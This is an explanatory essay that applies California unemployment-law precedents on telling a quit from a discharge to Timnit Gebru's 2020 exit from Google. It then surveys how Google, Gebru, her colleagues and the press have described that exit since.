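California, where Google has its headquarters, has detailed rules for telling a resignation from a dismissal, including when a worker says she will leave and her employer then ends the job sooner. The state's Employment Development Department uses these rules to decide who gets unemployment benefits, not whether a dismissal was lawful, and its *Misconduct MC 5* instructs staff not to question an employer's right to discharge a worker. The rules therefore can't show whether Google retaliated against Gebru, but they offer a detailed way to decide who ended her employment.

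### The moving party

Under *Unemployment Insurance Code section 1256*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a worker loses benefits if she left voluntarily without good cause or if her employer fired her for misconduct. The law presumes that neither happened unless the employer gives the department facts that overcome the presumption.

Officials distinguish a quit from a discharge by identifying the moving party, which the California Employment Development Department's *Voluntary Quit VQ 5* defines as whoever "places into motion the chain of events" that ends the employment. A worker has quit if she refuses to continue when work is available, and has been discharged if she wants to continue but the employer won't let her. When neither side wants to continue, the moving party is the one who first breaks off the relationship "through words or actions", and who started the conversation matters little.

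These formulas lead to different answers here. Gebru raised the subject of leaving, so Google can say that she started the process, though she could answer that it began with the order to withdraw her paper. But Megan Kacholia wrote the email that ended her employment.

### The precedents

The California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board has ruled on several comparable cases. In one, a bookkeeper named Joyce Powell told her employer in late October 1968 that she would leave on 15 November to move to Fresno. The employer let her work only until 31 October, because the start of the month was usually slow, and paid her nothing for the following two weeks, although she said she needed the money. The board held in *Precedent Benefit Decision No. P-B-39*, on 4 March 1969, that the employer had discharged her.

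The board had recently reached the opposite result in P-B-27. A worker gave notice on 21 December that she would leave at the end of the month. Her employer did not let her work after 26 December but paid her through the end of the month. She lost no wages, so the board treated the separation as a quit. An employer can therefore cut a notice period short without turning a resignation into a discharge, if it pays the worker for the full notice period.

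According to the California Employment Development Department's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, the worker in P-B-102 resigned effective once her employer found a replacement. She then missed three days of work. When she phoned on 26 June to say she would be back the next day, the employer told her not to come because it would handle her work itself. The replacement started on 2 July. The board held that she had quit on 26 June.

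In P-B-382, a worker gave notice on 8 June that her last day would be 24 June. She tried to withdraw it on 22 June, after her supervisor had interviewed several applicants. The board held that the employer could refuse, because a "clear and unequivocal resignation" makes the worker the moving party, meaning the one who ended the employment. Her supervisor said he would have looked favourably on a change of mind within a day or two.

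The board found no moving party in P-B-458. By the worker's account, the president of his company told him that they "should part company". The worker said he would be leaving, cleared his desk and left. The president thought the worker had resigned, while the worker thought he had been fired. Each had reasonably misunderstood the other, so the board called it neither a quit nor a discharge, and the worker remained eligible for benefits.

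California also recognises a "constructive quit", in which the employer dismisses the worker but the state treats her as having quit. This applies when the worker voluntarily did something that left the employer no reasonable alternative to discharging her, and she knew or should have known that she could lose her job for it. One example is a truck driver who loses his licence for drunk driving.

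Merle Norman Cosmetics tried to use this doctrine against its marketing director, Stephanie Kelley, in a case that resembles Gebru's more closely than any of the board's. Kelley had taken stress leave after filing a complaint that the company was retaliating against her for reporting sexual harassment. When she was due back, her lawyer asked the company for a written job description, confirmation of her pay and duties, an answer about holiday leave and a promise not to retaliate. The company's lawyer called these unacceptable conditions and, when her lawyer persisted, declared her employment over on 18 November 2010.

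In *Kelley v. California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board* (2014), the California Court of Appeal agreed with the trial court that Kelley had not quit. Her lawyer had never used the word "conditions" or said that she would stay away if the company refused. The company could have asked her, or waited to see whether she turned up. The court wrote that even if the emails were a kind of poker before a lawsuit, the company "had to call and see whether Kelley was bluffing". After the ruling, Spencer Skeen of the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins advised employers to exhaust all reasonable alternatives before firing someone in such a position.

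### Google's case

Google can argue that Gebru resigned, because she said she would leave if the company refused her conditions, and it did. Nobody at Google is known to have mentioned ending her employment before she did, and Kacholia's demands had concerned only the paper.

The California Court of Appeal's *Morgan v. Unemployment Ins. Appeals Bd* (1992) gives this some support. Malcolm Morgan, who worked for Honeywell, had received two written warnings and expected to lose his job. He agreed to resign in exchange for six more weeks of work. The court held that he had quit, because he resigned before Honeywell took any step to dismiss him, even though it probably would have.

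The California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board's decision P-B-102 helps Google more. The worker named no date, her departure depended on something her employer controlled, and the employer ended her work abruptly, yet the board still ruled that she had quit. The board indexes the decision under "Date of separation not definite", which describes Gebru's position well.

Although Kelley won, Google could also use the ruling to argue that Gebru resigned. The court said that a worker can constructively quit by making an "unequivocal demand" a condition of staying, if the employer has no obligation to meet the demand and the worker reasonably knows that it will end in termination. Kelley's lawyer had made requests, but Gebru herself used the word "conditions" on Twitter. Google doesn't seem to have been obliged to give her the reviewers' names, let alone a new review process.

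But the worker in P-B-102 had definitely resigned, with only the date left open, while Gebru had offered only to work out a date if Google refused. The refusal may have triggered her departure, but not for the same day, as Kacholia's reply acknowledged. So even if Gebru had resigned, Google cut her remaining time short, which makes the exit a discharge under P-B-39 if she lost wages as a result. Honeywell, by contrast, let Morgan work the full six weeks.

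### Gebru's case

Gebru can argue that she still had a job on 2 December, expected to keep it at least until she returned from her holiday and talked to Google, and lost it because Google would not let her continue. That account is close to the department's description of a discharge.

Powell's case is a good answer to the obvious objection that Gebru was willing to stay only on terms Google had just refused. Powell had firmly decided to leave and had named the day, but she wanted to work until then, and the board held that her employer had discharged her by not letting her. Planning to leave later is different from leaving now, and Gebru's plan was less definite than Powell's.

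Google had the same alternatives that the court pointed out to Merle Norman. Kacholia could have refused the conditions and asked Gebru whether she still meant to leave, or waited for Gebru to come back. In P-B-382, the supervisor would have considered letting the employee change their mind within a day or two, but Kacholia's reply left Gebru no time to change hers.

Kacholia cited the mailing-list email as the reason for making Gebru's exit immediate, though an employer doesn't need to find fault with a worker to accept her resignation. The more weight Google puts on that email, the more the exit looks like a discharge. Google could have argued that the email was misconduct, which would also have disqualified Gebru from benefits, but it would have needed to show a substantial and wilful breach of her duty to the company. Under the department's rules, a good-faith error of judgment is not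 enough.

A later ruling supports the same conclusion. Reena Johar went to Chicago with her supervisor's approval to care for her dying grandmother, and her employer decided while she was away that she had quit. In *Johar v. California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board* (2022), the California Court of Appeal held that a worker who leaves for good cause has not quit unless she clearly repudiates her obligation to return. As in Kelley's case, the judges wanted clear words from the worker before they would call it quitting. The comparison is limited, though, because Johar had set no conditions and made no threats.

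The board's middle category, mutual misunderstanding, fits only part of what happened. Kacholia may have reasonably read the conditions email as a resignation while Gebru reasonably thought it was an opening for talks. But nobody misunderstood the end date, which Kacholia knowingly brought forward. The department also recognises separation by mutual agreement, but Gebru never agreed to leave on 2 December.

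On the public facts, California officials would more likely have called this a discharge than a quit. Google has a plausible case, but it has to explain both the refusal and the immediate end of her employment, and P-B-102 is the only one of these precedents that helps much with the second.

### What could change the result

The exact wording of the email in which Gebru set out her conditions matters most. If she wrote that she was resigning unless Google met her terms, and left only the date to be settled, her case is closer to P-B-102. If she wrote that she and Google would need to discuss her future, Google had hardly any resignation to accept. Google would have to prove its reading, so any real ambiguity would favour her.

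Whether Google paid Gebru after 2 December could matter almost as much. No public account shows what period her final paycheck covered or whether Google paid her anything beyond her last day. If it paid her through a reasonable transition, it could cite P-B-27 and argue that she lost nothing. Even then, somebody would have to decide how long a transition would have lasted, since she had named no departure date.

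In December 2020, Vice reported that under California law a worker counts as fired if she announces that she will resign, gives a date and is then immediately terminated, "as Gebru was". But Gebru had given no date, and Vice's own article said that the two sides were to negotiate one. Also, under P-B-27, a worker who gives a date and has to stop early has still quit if her employer pays her until that date. Vice's conclusion may well be right, but the rule it cited doesn't establish it.

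Even if Gebru had been found to have quit, she might still have qualified for unemployment benefits. A worker who leaves for good cause can collect them if she first tried to keep the job, for instance by giving the employer a chance to fix the problem. The conditions Gebru set for staying could count as such an attempt.

No court or agency is publicly known to have ruled on the exit, and neither side has announced a lawsuit or settlement over it. A claim for unemployment benefits could have gone unreported, because California keeps those claims confidential.

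### How each side has described the exit since

Gebru's colleagues immediately rejected Google's account. Alex Hanna, a researcher on her team, tweeted that it was "incredibly wild" to get an email from a vice president saying that your boss had resigned when she hadn't, according to Data Center Dynamics. The team's letter of 7 December contradicted Jeff Dean's public statements and said that Gebru had not resigned. Vice reported that Samy Bengio, her direct manager, was unaware of any resignation. This is limited evidence against a resignation, since Gebru had sent her conditions to Kacholia, but it suggests that Kacholia had not checked her reading of Gebru's email with Bengio. By then 2,040 Google employees and 2,658 outside supporters had signed a petition on Gebru's behalf.

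Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to all staff on 9 December. In the memo, which Axios published, he avoided both disputed words and called the exit Gebru's "departure". He apologised that it had led some employees to question their place at Google, accepted responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily", and promised a review of what had happened. Gebru replied on Twitter that Pichai was sorry for how things had played out, not for what Google had done to her. She had a point, since "left" fits either account but still makes her the one who acted.

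The press was less careful. CJR's headline, *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020), stated the firing as fact, though the article attributed the claim to Gebru. Leslie Miley, a former Google employee, was more blunt, telling NPR, "You fired a Black woman over her private email while she was on vacation" (Allyn, 2020).

Google finished its review in February 2021 but did not publish the findings. Dean told staff he regretted that Gebru's exit had led some people to doubt their place at the company, and said Google should have handled it with more sensitivity. The company also announced new procedures for sensitive departures. Google was admitting faults in how it had treated her, but it did not withdraw its claim that she had resigned. On the same day, it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, and openly said it had dismissed her for violating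 its code of conduct.

Gebru still calls it a firing. When she appeared on Democracy Now! on 13 August 2026, the programme introduced her as having been fired for writing a paper on the dangers of large language models. Verso, the British publisher of her memoir *Deep Unlearning*, describes the book as culminating in her "high-profile firing from Google in 2020" for co-authoring that paper. Neither description mentions the email to the list. The memoir is not yet out, and its promotional text doesn't show whether Gebru quotes her conditions email in the book.
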